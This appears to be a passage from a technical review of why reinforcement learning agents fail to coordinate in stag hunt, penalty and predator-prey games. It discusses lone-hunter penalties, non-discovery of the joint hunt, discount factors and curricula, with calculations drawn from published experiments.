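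In the penalty game, the agents earn 10 if both choose action 1 or both choose action 3, and 2 if both choose action 2. If one chooses 1 and the other 3, they receive a penalty *k*. All other combinations earn 0. Against a partner who chooses at random, actions 1 and 3 average (10 + *k*)/3 and action 2 averages 2/3, so action 2, the safe choice, looks best once *k* is below −8. Claus and Boutilier ran 100 trials for each of a range of penalties down to −100, and the likelihood of reaching an outcome worth 10 fell as the penalty grew. At −100 the agents were virtually certain to end up earning 2. The agents incur this penalty only when both try for 10 but choose different actions, so neither has let the other down by playing safe.

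Better information about the payoffs did not help much. Claus and Boutilier also trained joint-action learners, which observe the partner's choice and keep a separate estimate for every combination of actions. Such an agent can learn that a pair of 1s yields 10. But to value each of its own actions, it averages the estimates for that action, weighted by how often the partner has made each choice. This average is roughly the value an independent learner estimates directly, and the two kinds of agent behaved much alike.

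Wei and Luke note that relative overgeneralization needs at least three actions per agent. This is easy to see in a two-action stag hunt with a shared reward, where the hare hunter also bears the lone stag hunter's loss, so *b* equals *c*. Against a random partner, stag averages (*a* + *c*)/2 and hare (*c* + *d*)/2, and since *a* is larger than *d*, stag is always ahead. In the ordinary stag hunt, the hare hunter does not share the loss, and two actions are enough for hare to have the higher average. Sharing rewards therefore protects agents in the simplest version of the game but not in larger ones, where a partner acting at random will usually do something other than hunt stag.

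### Predators that stop hunting

The usual gridworld test is a predator-prey game with a shared reward. The agents are predators, and two of them must stand next to a prey and choose "capture" in the same step to catch it. The team gains 10 points for a capture and loses points if one predator tries alone.

*Optimistic ε-Greedy Exploration for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested this game with penalties of −2 and −4. Its agents trained together and only acted separately, which gave them an advantage over independent learners. One method, VDN, predicts the team's return by adding up one value per agent. Another, QMIX, combines the individual values more flexibly, but a rise in one agent's value can never lower the team's. Under both methods, a predator has a single value for "capture" in a given situation, whatever its teammates are about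 to do. An agent can therefore be penalized for a teammate's mistake, as *Potentially Optimal Joint Actions Recognition for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) points out about methods like QMIX.

QMIX learned to do nothing and earned a return of zero. VDN learned to hunt when the penalty was −2 but failed when it was −4. OW-QMIX and CW-QMIX, which give good joint actions more weight in training, and QTRAN, which adds networks to correct the estimates, handled the penalties but learned slowly.

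A rough calculation suggests why changing the penalty from −2 to −4 matters. Suppose two predators stand next to a prey, and one of them chooses among six actions (four moves, waiting and capturing) with equal probability. If the other predator captures, the team's average reward is (10 − 5*P*)/6, where *P* is the size of the penalty. If it does anything else, the average is −*P*/6, because the random predator sometimes tries to capture alone. Capturing is the better choice only while *P* is below 2.5, and VDN succeeded at −2 and failed at −4. But the calculation leaves out later rewards and other predators, and it does not explain why QMIX failed even at −2.

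A one-step game from the same work shows more directly what goes wrong in QMIX. Two agents have three actions each. They receive 8 if both choose the first action, −12 if only one does, and 0 otherwise. During training, they always chose at random. QMIX valued all five combinations involving the first action at −7.76, including the one worth 8. This value is close to −8, the average of the five rewards.

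Zhang and colleagues argue that the estimate is so low partly because the agents rarely sample the best combination. To test this, they gave each agent a second estimate that rises whenever a return exceeds it and otherwise hardly changes, and they used it only to choose exploratory actions. With the mismatch penalty still at 12, the agents tried the best combination more often, and QMIX's estimate of its value was 7.8. With the same kind of exploration, agents trained with either QMIX or VDN learned to hunt in the gridworld at both penalties. Exploration may not explain all of the gridworld result, because those agents also had an additional network that helped compute their learning targets.

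Ordinary exploration did not have this effect. At a penalty of −4, Zhang and colleagues tried QMIX with random actions, with noise added to the estimates, and with a bonus reward for surprising outcomes. The predators ended up doing nothing in all three cases. Undirected exploration produces some joint captures but many more lone attempts.

Teammates can also cause lone attempts even if they don't learn. McAlinden, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Centralized Critics for N-Agent Ad Hoc Teamwork*, trained agents to hunt alongside teammates with fixed policies. Catching a stag took two agents, catching a hare took one, and the team received a penalty when an agent attempted a stag alone. During training, a network called a critic estimated how much reward to expect, and the agents learned from the difference between that estimate and the reward they received. One version of the critic used only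 the trained agents' past observations and actions. The agents learned faster with a second version that also used the teammates' histories. With one of the two algorithms tested, the gain was statistically significant for three of four types of teammate.

A critic that has observed a teammate ignoring stags can predict that a hunt with that teammate will fail, so the failure counts less against hunting. But McAlinden and colleagues proved that accurate critics with and without this information rate an action the same on average. The information doesn't change which action is better against the mix of teammates. It sometimes reduces noise in the learning signal and sometimes adds to it. In one of their worked examples, the variance fell from 0.221 to 0.124, but it rose to 0.281 in a variant where the agents rarely chose the action in question. The experiment used only one penalty, so it doesn't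 show how the penalty's size affects learning.

### Earlier predator-prey results

Older experiments gave similar results. Li, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Implicit Coordination Graphs for Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, put eight predators and eight prey on a 10 × 10 board and raised the penalty in steps from zero. Without a penalty, predators that saw only their surroundings did about as well as predators whose policy received everyone's observations. With a penalty, the first group learned slowly and settled below the best return, while the second never earned a positive return. Li and colleagues attribute the second group's failure to the size of its input and an inefficient way of combining it. The policy also drew each predator's action separately, so exploring predators still attacked alone despite the shared observations. Li and colleagues write that relative overgeneralization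 in this game typically leads all the predators to crowd into a corner.

Shi, Liu and Peng (2022), in *CURO*, used a board of the same size and a penalty of −2, then made the task harder by requiring three predators for each capture. The table lists their results beside the newer ones. WQMIX is the family of methods that includes OW-QMIX and CW-QMIX.

| Experiment | Predators needed | Penalty | Failed | Learned to hunt |
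|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 2 | −2 | QMIX | VDN, OW-QMIX, CW-QMIX, QTRAN, optimistic exploration |
| Zhang and colleagues | 2 | −4 | QMIX, VDN | OW-QMIX, CW-QMIX, QTRAN, optimistic exploration |
| Shi and colleagues | 2 | −2 | QMIX, QPLEX | WQMIX, CURO |
| Shi and colleagues | 3 | −2 | QMIX, QPLEX, WQMIX | CURO |

QPLEX fails even though, unlike QMIX, it can represent any pattern of joint values, including one in which "capture" is good with a partner and bad without. Shi and colleagues attribute the failure to random exploration, which gave QPLEX too few successful captures to learn from.

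The last row shows that whether a penalty is too large depends on the task. By the same rough calculation as before, requiring three predators lowers the largest tolerable penalty from 2.5 to less than 1, because two teammates acting at random rarely try to capture at the same moment. That experiment also used a larger board and more predators, so the stricter rule may not explain the whole difference.

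CURO, the method that succeeded in both tasks, trains the agents first with a smaller penalty and then with the full one. For QMIX, carrying over the learned values was not enough, because exploring agents soon collected so many penalties in the harder task that they could unlearn the hunt, as in the calculation with *c* = −100. Shi and colleagues therefore also carried over the stored experiences from the easier task, which kept successful captures in the training data for a while. They found that policy gradient methods can also suffer from relative overgeneralization, so the problem isn't limited to learners that store a value for each action.

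### A stag that comes to the hunter

*Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones* (Peysakhovich and Lerer, 2017) uses a Markov Stag Hunt in which an agent can run into the stag by accident, unlike in the predator-prey games, where a capture attempt is a deliberate action. Two agents move on a 5 × 5 board with one stag and, in place of hares, two plants. An agent that steps on a plant gains 1 point. If the agents step on the stag together, each gains 5. An agent that steps on it alone is gored and loses *g* points, the lone-hunter penalty. Each agent here receives its own reward and learns by policy gradient.

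Peysakhovich and Lerer first varied the penalty in a one-shot game with *a* = 2 and *b* = *d* = 1. Selfish pairs, in which each agent learned only from its own reward, reached the joint hunt less often as *c* fell. The same happened on the board as *g* rose. In each training run, the agents ended up either hunting regularly or avoiding the stag, so the average payoff fell because fewer pairs learned to hunt. Only the goring loss changed between these conditions, so the penalty must have caused the difference, although the board adds difficulties that the one-shot game lacks.

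The stag's movement is one of those difficulties. At every step it heads for the nearest agent, though it can never catch one that keeps moving away. An untrained agent wanders at random with the stag close by and soon steps on it, while the other agent is probably somewhere else. To earn a reward from the encounter, the second agent would have to wander onto the same square at the same moment.

If the second agent were equally likely to be on any of the 25 squares, an encounter would bring 5 points one time in 25 and a goring the other 24 times, so the average would be negative for any *g* above about 0.2. In the one-shot game, a partner who picks at random joins half the hunts. If a joint hunt is also worth 5 points there, the average reward from hunting turns negative only when a lone hunter loses more than 5 points. The stag's behaviour on the board makes early hunts far more likely to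 be lone ones, so both agents learn to keep away at a much smaller penalty.

### What "fear" means here

Fear, as a property of the payoffs, is *d* − *c*. When those agents retreated from the stag, an observer might have said they had learned to fear it, but the nearest equivalent within the agent is a low learned value for hunting or, in a policy gradient learner, just a low probability of hunting.

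*Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes relative overgeneralization as adapting "too cautiously" to noisy or misaligned partners. That fits the behaviour, but a standard learner has no dislike of risk. It would choose a hare worth 2 just as readily over a stag that always gave a reward of 1.5.

An independent learner in the one-shot game has a low estimate of what hunting is worth, but no separate belief about whether its partner will hunt. The estimate would be equally low if the partner were unreliable or if the stag were worth little, and it can rise only after the agent hunts again. A person who stays at home, by contrast, may believe that the other hunter won't come, and may change their mind on hearing that she has set out. Joint-action learners do keep something like a forecast by counting the partner's past choices. They still settled for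 a payoff of 2 in the penalty game, because the count correctly showed that the partner had stopped trying for 10.

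## Failing to find the joint hunt at all

Agents can also settle on hares without ever having learned the value of a joint hunt, because they have hardly ever reached the stag together. This is non-discovery, whereas the predators that gave up capturing prey showed avoidance. They had tried it often, and lost more reward from failures than they gained from successes. In both cases, the graph of rewards levels off at the value of a hare. But a smaller lone-hunter penalty helps only agents that avoid the hunt, while agents that haven't discovered it need more chances to be at the stag together.

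Setting the penalty to zero is one way to tell whether agents are failing to find the joint hunt or avoiding it. *Breakthrough the Suboptimal Stable Point in Value-Factorization-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a predator-prey experiment with eight agents, where a capture required at least two. Without a penalty, every method learned to hunt. When only the penalty was changed, rising towards 5, the existing methods stopped choosing "capture" and their return fell to about zero, so they were avoiding the joint hunt rather than failing to find it.

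The opposite case has no penalty. Aydeniz, Loftin and Tumer (2026), in *Counterfactual Conditional Likelihood Rewards for Multiagent Exploration*, trained agents on tasks that give a reward only if a minimum number of them coordinate, so most combinations of actions give the agents nothing to learn from. Rewarding each agent for its own new observations helped less than one might expect, because the agents explored without regard to what their teammates were exploring. Agents learned faster and earned substantially more reward with a bonus based on how an agent's latest observation fits with those of its teammates. Combining the two bonuses worked better still.

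### One game on eight boards

In *Environment Complexity and Nash Equilibria in a Sequential Social Dilemma*, Mustafa Yasir and three colleagues put two agents, a stag and two plants on a 5 × 5 board. Two agents that step on the stag together gain 25 each. An agent that steps on a plant gains 2, and one that steps on the stag alone loses 1. After its first reward of any kind, an agent stays frozen until the other has received one too, and then the episode ends. Each agent therefore gets one payoff per episode, as in the one-shot game with *a* = 25, *b* = *d* = 2 and *c* = −1.

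Yasir and colleagues trained independent PPO agents on eight versions of the stag hunt, with five runs of 4 million steps for each. The rewards were the same in every version, and both agents could see where everything was. The versions covered every combination of three features: whether the agents started in the two upper corners or on random squares, whether the stag started in the centre or on a random square, and whether it moved towards the nearest agent or at random.

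| Agents start | Stag starts | Stag chases | Stag moves at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the corners | In the centre | Mostly hunting | Foraging |
| On random squares | In the centre | Mostly hunting | Foraging |
| In the corners | On a random square | Mostly hunting | Mostly hunting |
| On random squares | On a random square | Mostly hunting | Foraging |

A pair that always hunts together earns 50 per episode, and a pair that always forages earns 4. In the three variants marked "foraging", the combined reward rarely rose above 4. In the other five, the reward came much closer to 50 but never settled there, so those agents still foraged some of the time.

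Yasir and colleagues attribute the failures to the complexity of the environment, meaning how many of its features are random. The table only partly supports this explanation. The agents failed when the stag's movement was the only random feature, yet they learned to hunt in two of the three variants with two random features. The stag moved randomly in every variant where they failed, but under one pair of starting rules they learned to hunt even when it moved randomly.

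### More training and different early rewards

The three failures might have come from poor settings or too little training. To check, Yasir and colleagues ran five trials in each variant, varying seven settings. These included the learning rate, the discount factor and a bonus for keeping the policy random, which the original runs had lacked. They then trained new agents with the best settings for 48 million steps, twelve times as long as before. The combined reward stayed at about 4.

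Five trials is a small search over seven settings, and the search picked the settings that produced the highest reward. If no trial found the joint hunt, it picked the settings whose agents foraged most reliably, possibly because they explored least. Still, the runs were long, so more training alone is unlikely to have solved the problem.

Changing the early rewards solved the problem. For the first 2 million steps, plants gave no reward and each step carried a penalty of 0.5, while the rewards for joint and lone hunting stayed at 25 and −1. The agents then trained for another 2 million steps with the original rewards. This kind of staged training is called a curriculum. In all three variants, the agents ended up with far more reward than they could have gotten by foraging.

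The mauling penalty was there throughout, so it can't have been enough to prevent hunting by itself. The plants were probably the bigger obstacle. An agent that wanders onto one gains 2 and takes no further part in the episode, so it learns to repeat the move and loses its chance of a joint hunt. The penalty for each step may also have helped, because it made a mauling no worse than two more steps of wandering. The curriculum introduced both changes at once, so the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

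Tang and colleagues had used a similar remedy on a similar board, where a monster chased the agents. The reward was 5 for catching it together, −2 for meeting it alone and 2 for an apple. They trained pairs of agents on many versions of the game with random rewards for these three events, tested the pairs on the original game, and then trained the best pair further on it. Pairs learned to hunt in versions where apples were worth nothing and meeting the monster alone carried no penalty. Some pairs met on one square and waited for the monster. Others met and then walked towards it together, which was more efficient, and the final stage of training always led to this second strategy.

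None of the methods that trained only on the original rewards did as well, even when the agents shared their rewards. One of those methods added a bonus for rarely seen observations. With two agents, a monster and two apples on 25 squares, there are millions of possible observations, so the bonus can have done little to favour the few in which both agents stood on the monster.

Physical skills can be just as hard to discover. *Co-jump* (2026) describes two four-legged robots that learned to jump cooperatively onto a target 0.8 metres high. Their training began in less than full Earth gravity, and without that stage the success rate collapsed. The jumping robot still reached 1.06 metres, about as high as in a successful jump, but it went straight up and missed the target by 0.82 metres, so it never received the reward that would have taught it to aim.

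### Is foraging really risk dominant?

Yasir and colleagues conclude that the failed agents had converged on the risk-dominant equilibrium. They call foraging risk dominant because it limits the damage a non-cooperating partner can do. But hunting is risk dominant by the standard definition. With payoffs of 25, 2, −1 and 2, the critical belief *p*\* is 3/26, or about 0.12. If a partner hunts half the time, hunting yields 12 on average, six times as much as a plant.

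These rewards may not reflect the payoffs of a game that takes many steps to play, so Yasir and colleagues also measured the payoffs over 5,000 episodes, using the method of Leibo and colleagues. They took foraging policies from the ordinary runs and hunting policies from the curriculum. The table gives the first agent's average payoffs in the three variants where ordinary training had failed, along with the *p*\* calculated from them.

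| Agents start | Stag starts | *a* | *b* | *c* | *d* | *p*\* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the corners | In the centre | 15.29 | 2.02 | 0.49 | 1.98 | 0.10 |
| On random squares | In the centre | 10.76 | 1.95 | 0.45 | 1.93 | 0.14 |
| On random squares | On a random square | 8.38 | 1.96 | 0.42 | 1.95 | 0.19 |

All three are stag hunts in which hunting is risk dominant by a wide margin. Even in the last, hunting averages 4.4 and foraging about 2 against a partner who picks between the two policies by tossing a coin.

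The reward is 25 for a joint hunt and at most 2 for anything else, so the averages imply that the trained hunters must have caught the stag together in about 60 per cent of episodes in the first variant and about a third in the last. A randomly moving stag remained difficult to hunt even for agents that had learned how. When their partner foraged, the hunters averaged almost 0.5 instead of −1, which means that they ended about half of those episodes on a plant. Hunting alone therefore reduced their reward less in practice than the mauling penalty suggests.

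Joint foraging is still an equilibrium of the measured game, because a forager who switched to the hunting policy against another forager would earn about 1.5 less. But a *p*\* below 0.2 gives no reason to expect two learners to end up foraging. The low *p*\* also helps to explain why the curriculum's effect lasted. Once both agents could hunt, one would have had to become very unreliable before the other earned more by foraging.

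Distrust of the partner can't be the whole cause either. In the one-shot game, a single controller that chose for both hunters would quickly find the joint hunt. Yasir and colleagues trained such a controller on the board, using one PPO policy to move both agents and maximise their total reward. It failed in the same three variants, so the problem can arise without two separate learners. However, the controller was not a consistently good learner. Its runs in the other variants ended with widely different strategies, even when nothing on the board was random.

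This failure can arise even with a single agent. In *Q-Learning Lab* (2026), an agent could reach a pit in four steps or a more valuable goal in eight, and reaching either ended the episode. By the paper's calculation, going to the goal was the better policy unless the pit's reward exceeded about 7.8. With a pit reward of 5, the agent still ended in the pit in all ten runs because it fell in before it could discover the goal. A plant has the same effect in the stag hunt because it is easy to reach and ends an agent's part in the episode.

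### What the measured payoffs leave out

The measured matrix describes a choice between two trained policies, one of which can already hunt, and an untrained agent doesn't have that choice. In these three variants, ordinary training never produced a hunting policy, so Yasir and colleagues had to use the curriculum to train one for the matrix.

Leibo and colleagues had warned about this gap. An agent usually learns whether to cooperate and how to do so at the same time, and one kind of policy may be much harder to learn than the other for reasons the payoffs don't capture. It may also be difficult to learn how to cooperate with a partner that persistently defects. Larger neural networks had opposite effects in their two games, leading to more joint captures in the pack-hunting game but more attacks on the other agent in the apple-gathering game. They attribute this to the larger networks'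 ability to learn the more complicated behaviour, which was cooperation in pack hunting and aggression in apple gathering.

Whether hunting is worthwhile for an untrained agent on the board depends on how often a wandering partner happens to be on the stag's square at the right moment. If the partner is again equally likely to be on any of the 25 squares, this happens 4 per cent of the time, and stepping on the stag yields an average of (25 − 24)/25, or 0.04, compared with 2 for a plant. Because 4 per cent is well below the critical 12 per cent, foraging is the better reply to an untrained partner, even though hunting is risk dominant.

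Removing the mauling penalty would raise the average from 0.04 to only 1, half the value of a plant. In the formula *pa* + (1 − *p*)*c*, avoidance results mainly from a very low *c*, and non-discovery from a very low *p*. The two can occur together, but here *p* matters more.

Joint hunts would also be rare in early training. If both agents wander independently and every square is equally likely, both are on the stag in one step out of 625, and at least one is on the stag or a plant in 141 steps out of 625. So the first reward would come from a joint hunt in only about one episode in 141. In all the others, at least one agent would be frozen before the pair could hunt the stag together. These odds get worse as the agents learn to head for the plants.

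### Chasing, wandering and fleeing stags

How the stag moves changes these odds. In Peysakhovich and Lerer's game, a stag that chased the agents made cooperation harder, because early on they often met it alone. But in Yasir and colleagues' game, the agents learned to hunt in every variant where the stag chased them. A likely reason is that the reward for a joint hunt there was 25 times the penalty for a mauling, so a few lucky encounters could outweigh many bad ones. A chasing stag also makes the hunt easier to carry out, because two agents can stand on the same square and wait for it. If the stag moves at random, they have to predict where it will be and get there in the same step.

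Learning to hunt a stag that runs away is even harder. Peysakhovich and Lerer report that agents never learned to do it, because they were unlikely to both step on the stag at the same time while exploring. They give no figures and mention only "reasonably large" goring penalties. Those penalties may also have discouraged hunting, but the explanation would hold without them.

Two agents moving at random would seldom get near a fleeing stag together, and even then they would probably fail to catch it. Suppose they have trapped it in a corner, with one agent on each of the two neighbouring squares. If each picks one of four directions at random, both step onto the stag with probability 1/16, and exactly one does with probability 6/16. A lone attempt is therefore six times as likely as a joint one, even from the best possible position.

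When success depends on such coincidences, two runs with the same settings can end very differently. In his undergraduate thesis, *The Evolution of Trust*, whose code Yasir and colleagues adapted, Nesterov-Rappoport (2022) calls the first joint hunt "a matter of chance". He trained one pair of agents with a mauling penalty of 0.5 and another with a penalty of 1. The pair with the smaller penalty hunted occasionally but never learned to seek out the stag. The other pair did no better at first, but about halfway through training its rewards began rising to levels that he thought only deliberate hunting could explain. He suggests that the greater risk made cooperation more attractive, but he ran each penalty only once, so the second pair may just have been luckier.

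## Short horizons and early rewards

An agent's time horizon affects its choice between stag and hare only under certain conditions, and the simplest version of the game meets none of them. Rousseau blamed the loss of the deer on hunters who did not think ahead, and shortsightedness is still a plausible explanation when learning agents settle for hares. A stag usually takes longer to catch than a hare, and an agent with a low discount factor gives little weight to late rewards.

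### Where patience changes nothing

Suppose two agents play the running example repeatedly with no memory of earlier rounds, and the partner hunts stag six times in ten. Stag then averages 2.2 per round and hare 2. If an agent with γ = 0.9 always chooses stag after the current round, future rounds add 19.8 to either choice, so stag totals 22 and hare 21.8. The difference is 0.2, the same as for an agent that ignores future rounds.

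Each action is worth its immediate reward plus γ*V*, where *V* is the value of all later rounds. The next round is the same whichever action the agent has just taken, so γ*V* cancels when the two actions are compared. The critical belief *p*\* therefore stays at 4/7 for every γ.

The agent's choice affects later rounds because the partner is also learning, and a successful hunt makes the partner more likely to hunt again. An independent learner without memory can't take this into account, because it can't connect its action in one round with the partner's action in the next.

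The horizon starts to matter in three kinds of case:

- The actions take different amounts of time, or one of them ends the episode.
- The agents' policies react to past play, so an action now changes what the partner does later.
- The learning algorithm cuts off or blurs distant rewards, even if γ gives them full weight.

### When the hare comes first

Suppose an agent can catch a hare at step *k*, while a hunt ends at step *n* with either the reward *a* or the loss *c*. Let *b* equal *d*, as in the running example. Seen from the start, the hare is worth γ^*k* × *d* and the hunt is worth γ^*n* × (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*c*). The two are equal when

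*p*\* = (γ^(*k* − *n*) × *d* − *c*) / (*a* − *c*).

If the hare comes first, *k* − *n* is negative, so γ raised to that power is greater than 1 and the hare counts for more. The table shows this effect in the running example when the hare is one step away and the stag is six steps away.

| γ | Value of the joint hunt's 5 points, seen from step 1 | *p*\* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.00 | 0.57 |
| 0.99 | 4.75 | 0.59 |
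| 0.95 | 3.87 | 0.65 |
| 0.9 | 2.95 | 0.77 |
| 0.85 | 2.22 | 0.93 |
| 0.8 | 1.64 | none |

Below a γ of about 0.83, discounting over the wait reduces the stag's 5 points to less than 2, so the hare is the better choice even if the partner is certain to come. The discounted game is then no longer a stag hunt, because *a* is no longer greater than *b*. Two agents that take hares are maximising the objective the designer gave them, and a single controller with the same γ would also send both after hares. Anyone who adds up the undiscounted rewards will see each agent earning 2 instead of 5, and may mistake this for a failure to coordinate. Raising γ would fix the problem, but making the partner more reliable would not.

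Discounting has little effect at the values of γ that designers usually choose, unless the wait is long. If a stag is worth 2.5 hares, an immediate hare is worth more once the wait for the stag reaches 92 steps at a γ of 0.99, but only 9 steps at 0.9. In the game of Yasir and colleagues, a share of the stag was worth 12.5 plants, so even at 0.9 it would have been worth waiting up to 23 steps for. They searched over training settings, including γ, but agents still failed to hunt in some variants.

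### Hares that come back

The formula assumes that each agent makes one catch. If the hares reappear, a hunter also gives up all the hares it could have caught in the meantime. Suppose a hare takes three steps and a hunt six. An agent with γ close to 1 in effect compares rewards per step, which are 0.83 for joint hunts and 0.67 for hares. Joint hunting still pays more, but each attempt now costs two hares instead of one, so the agent needs a more reliable partner. If a failed hunt also takes *n* steps,

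*p*\* = ((*n*/*k*) × *d* − *c*) / (*a* − *c*),

which is 6/7, or 86 per cent, compared with 57 per cent for a single catch. If a hare took only one step, six of them would bring in 12 points during one hunt, and no partner could make the stag worthwhile. A patient agent would have more reason to take hares than one that thought only of its next catch.

Reappearing hares also raise the γ an agent needs to prefer the stag when its partner is certain to come. With the same three and six steps, the stag is the better choice above a γ of about 0.74 if there is one catch, and above about 0.87 if the prey keeps reappearing.

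Published versions of the game differ in what happens after a catch. Yasir and colleagues allowed each agent only one catch per episode. In the Markov Stag Hunt of Peysakhovich and Lerer, a plant or stag reappears elsewhere after the agents catch it. A share of the stag is worth five plants there, so two reliable hunters do better together if a joint hunt takes less than five times as long as reaching a plant. *Learning to Steer Markovian Agents under Model Uncertainty* (2024) describes a 3 × 3 board where any catch sends both agents back to opposite corners. A 16-step episode has room for eight joint catches, but an agent that catches a hare also interrupts the other's hunt.

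### When the penalty arrives

So far, the lone hunter has suffered its loss at the step when a joint hunt would have succeeded. An earlier loss makes hunting less attractive. In the running example, with γ at 0.9, the hare at step 1 and the joint catch at step 6, moving the loss from step 6 to step 1 raises *p*\* from 0.77 to 0.81. The loss probably comes early in the Markov Stag Hunt too, because its chasing stag can gore one agent well before the other arrives.

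A late penalty has the opposite effect. Suppose an agent can reach either animal in one step, but the penalty for hunting stag alone comes ten steps later, for example through an injury that slows the agent down. At a γ of 0.9, the loss of 2 counts as only 0.7, and *p*\* falls from 0.57 to 0.47. Stag is then risk dominant for a shortsighted agent, while hare is risk dominant for a farsighted one. Short horizons therefore favour whichever action brings rewards early and penalties late, which could be either stag or hare.

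### Harvest and Escalation

In the Harvest game of Peysakhovich and Lerer, agents are tempted to collect a reward too soon. Two agents on a 5 × 5 board gather plants that appear at random, up to four at a time. Each plant starts young and matures after a random number of steps. A young plant gives 1 point to the agent that picks it, while a mature plant gives 2 points to both agents, whichever one picks it. Waiting is the payoff-dominant equilibrium, but an agent that waits gets nothing if its partner picks the plant young.

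When both agents can reach a single plant, each gets 2 points if both wait. If only one grabs it, that agent gets 1 and the other gets 0. If both rush for it, each gets there first half the time and averages 0.5. The payoffs are therefore *a* = 2, *b* = 1, *c* = 0 and *d* = 0.5, and *p*\* is 1/3.

Suppose the plant stays young for ten steps on average. At a γ of 0.99, the 2 points for waiting are worth 1.82 at the start, and *p*\* is 0.38. At 0.95 they are worth 1.31, and *p*\* is 0.62. Below about 0.91 they are worth less than the single point for grabbing, so grabbing is the best reply even to a partner that waits. Joint waiting is still worth more than the 0.5 that each agent gets if both grab, until γ falls below about 0.77. Between those two values, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. In the earlier example, where *b* equalled *d*, a low γ made the hare best for everyone, but in Harvest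 lowering γ first creates greed, because an agent that grabs early gains at its partner's expense.

This calculation leaves out the other plants on the board, and Peysakhovich and Lerer reported results for different levels of risk, not different discount factors. They did find that the length of the young stage matters for another reason. They argue that it changes what agents earn while wandering at random, though not what they earn on average by always waiting or always rushing. If plants are mature for three-quarters of their lives, a wandering agent collects 1.75 points per plant, compared with 1.25 if they are mature for only a quarter. When the mature stage is long, untrained agents often happen upon mature plants, and once one agent waits, the other easily learns to wait too.

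In their Escalation game, two agents score by stepping together onto a lit square. Each time they do, each gets 1 point and a neighbouring square lights up. If one of them breaks the streak, the other loses a multiple of the streak's length and the game ends. The possible loss therefore grows with each step, while the reward stays at 1 point.

Suppose the multiple is 1, the streak has reached ten, and two agents that stop together lose nothing. An agent that counts only the next point should continue only if it is more than 91 per cent sure that its partner will continue. If a partner who takes the next step is certain to take ten more, an agent that also counts those later points needs to be only 48 per cent sure when γ is 1, and 59 per cent sure when γ is 0.9. A longer horizon encourages cooperation here because only agents that continue receive the later rewards.

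Escalation also lets agents start small. Each streak length is a possible equilibrium, so a pair can settle on a streak of five if ten is too risky. Peysakhovich and Lerer found that the average payoff changed smoothly as the risk changed, whereas pairs in Harvest and the Markov Stag Hunt learned to cooperate either almost always or almost never. They saw the same smooth pattern in a version based on the video game Pong, where agents learned from the pixels on the screen. Each hit gave both players a point, and when one player missed the ball, the other took a loss that grew with the length of the rally.

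### Starting beside the hares

If early rewards draw agents away from the stag, starting them closer to it should help. Nguyen, Venkatesh and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Theory of Mind with Guilt Aversion Facilitates Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, using a 4 × 4 board with a moving stag, fixed hares and obstacles. The agents started either near the stag or near the hares. The payoffs were *a* = 4, *b* = 3, *c* = 0 and *d* = 2, so *p*\* was 2/3. The episode ended as soon as either agent reached a hare or both caught the stag.

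PPO agents that learned only from their own rewards failed to cooperate, whether they started near the hares or near the stag. When they started near the hares, they learned to catch hares very early in training. Agents with an additional reward term that took account of the partner's outcome learned to hunt together from both positions, so this kind of learner could discover the joint hunt.

Discounting is unlikely to explain much of the failure. At the common γ of 0.99, a stag that takes three steps longer than a hare raises *p*\* only from 0.67 to 0.69. The rule that a hare ends the episode probably did more harm than discounting when the agents started near the hares. If the stag is four steps away and one agent wanders onto a hare after one step, the episode ends before they can catch the stag, and the other agent learns only that hunting it earned nothing. This should have happened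 less often when agents started near the stag, but hare was still risk dominant.

### How the algorithm shortens the horizon

A delayed reward can be at a disadvantage even if γ is 1. Many value learners update one move at a time, adjusting the estimate for each move towards the reward it brought plus the estimated value of the best next move. If a hunt takes six moves, the reward at the end has to change the estimates for the last five before it affects the estimate for the first.

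Suppose the learning rate is 0.1, all estimates for the hunt start at 0, and every hunt succeeds. The first success changes only the estimate for the last move. The estimate for the first move does not change until the sixth success, when it rises to 0.000005. If the agent already values a hare at 2, its estimate for the first move towards the stag exceeds that only after 51 successful hunts, which two agents that are still exploring may never complete. In the one-shot game, where a hunt takes a single move, five successes are enough.

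Methods that update every move from the total reward that followed it do not have this delay. But the total also depends on later events, including the partner's exploratory moves, so the learning signal is noisier.

Discounting can also affect learning in a repeated matrix game, even though γ cancels when the true values of actions are compared. *Deterministic Model of Incremental Multi-Agent Boltzmann Q-Learning* (Goll, Heitzig and Barfuss, 2025) examined Q-learning, a standard method that updates only the estimated value of the action the agent has just taken. Earlier mathematical models had assumed that the estimates for all actions change together, which removes γ from the learning process as well.

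In the stag hunt, an agent that has taken hares for a long time values a hare at 2/(1 − γ), because its estimate includes all the future hares. That is 2 if γ is 0 and 20 if γ is 0.9. Suppose its estimate for stag is still 0 when the partner becomes perfectly reliable. With a learning rate of 0.1, the estimate for stag overtakes the one for hare after 5 joint hunts if γ is 0, after 20 if it is 0.9 and after 41 if it is 0.99. Future rewards are worth the same whichever action the agent takes now, but at first only its estimate for hare includes them. Very high starting estimates would remove stag's disadvantage or even reverse it.

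Goll and colleagues studied the prisoner's dilemma with *a* = 3, *b* = 5, *c* = 0 and *d* = 1. At their standard exploration setting, there was a single resting point, where each agent cooperated about 23 per cent of the time. Changing γ did not move this point. The agents settled there when γ was below about 0.75, but above that, even a slight difference between them led to endless oscillation. When its partner changes, an agent quickly updates its estimate for its usual action but is slower to update the estimate for its rarer action, so it is always reacting to outdated information about its partner.

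This could take a long time to show. At a γ of 0.8, one pair that began by cooperating with probabilities 0.9 and 0.7 seemed to settle on mutual cooperation, but cooperation collapsed after about two million steps. Stopping the run after a million steps would have suggested that a longer horizon had produced stable cooperation. The stag hunt can have more than one resting point, so these results may not carry over to it directly.

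Learning can settle even when γ is high. Arslan and Yüksel (2015), in *Decentralized Q-Learning for Stochastic Teams and Games*, developed versions of Q-learning that almost surely converge to an equilibrium in large classes of discounted games, even though each agent ignores the others. Their method builds on a process in which an agent sometimes keeps its old policy after finding a better reply, which prevents the agents from endlessly changing policies in response to each other. The equilibrium can still be a poor one, so the agents may not hunt the stag.

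### Evidence from the prisoner's dilemma

Experiments that vary only γ or the episode length in a stag hunt appear to be very rare. Most of the evidence that patience promotes cooperation comes from the prisoner's dilemma and related games.

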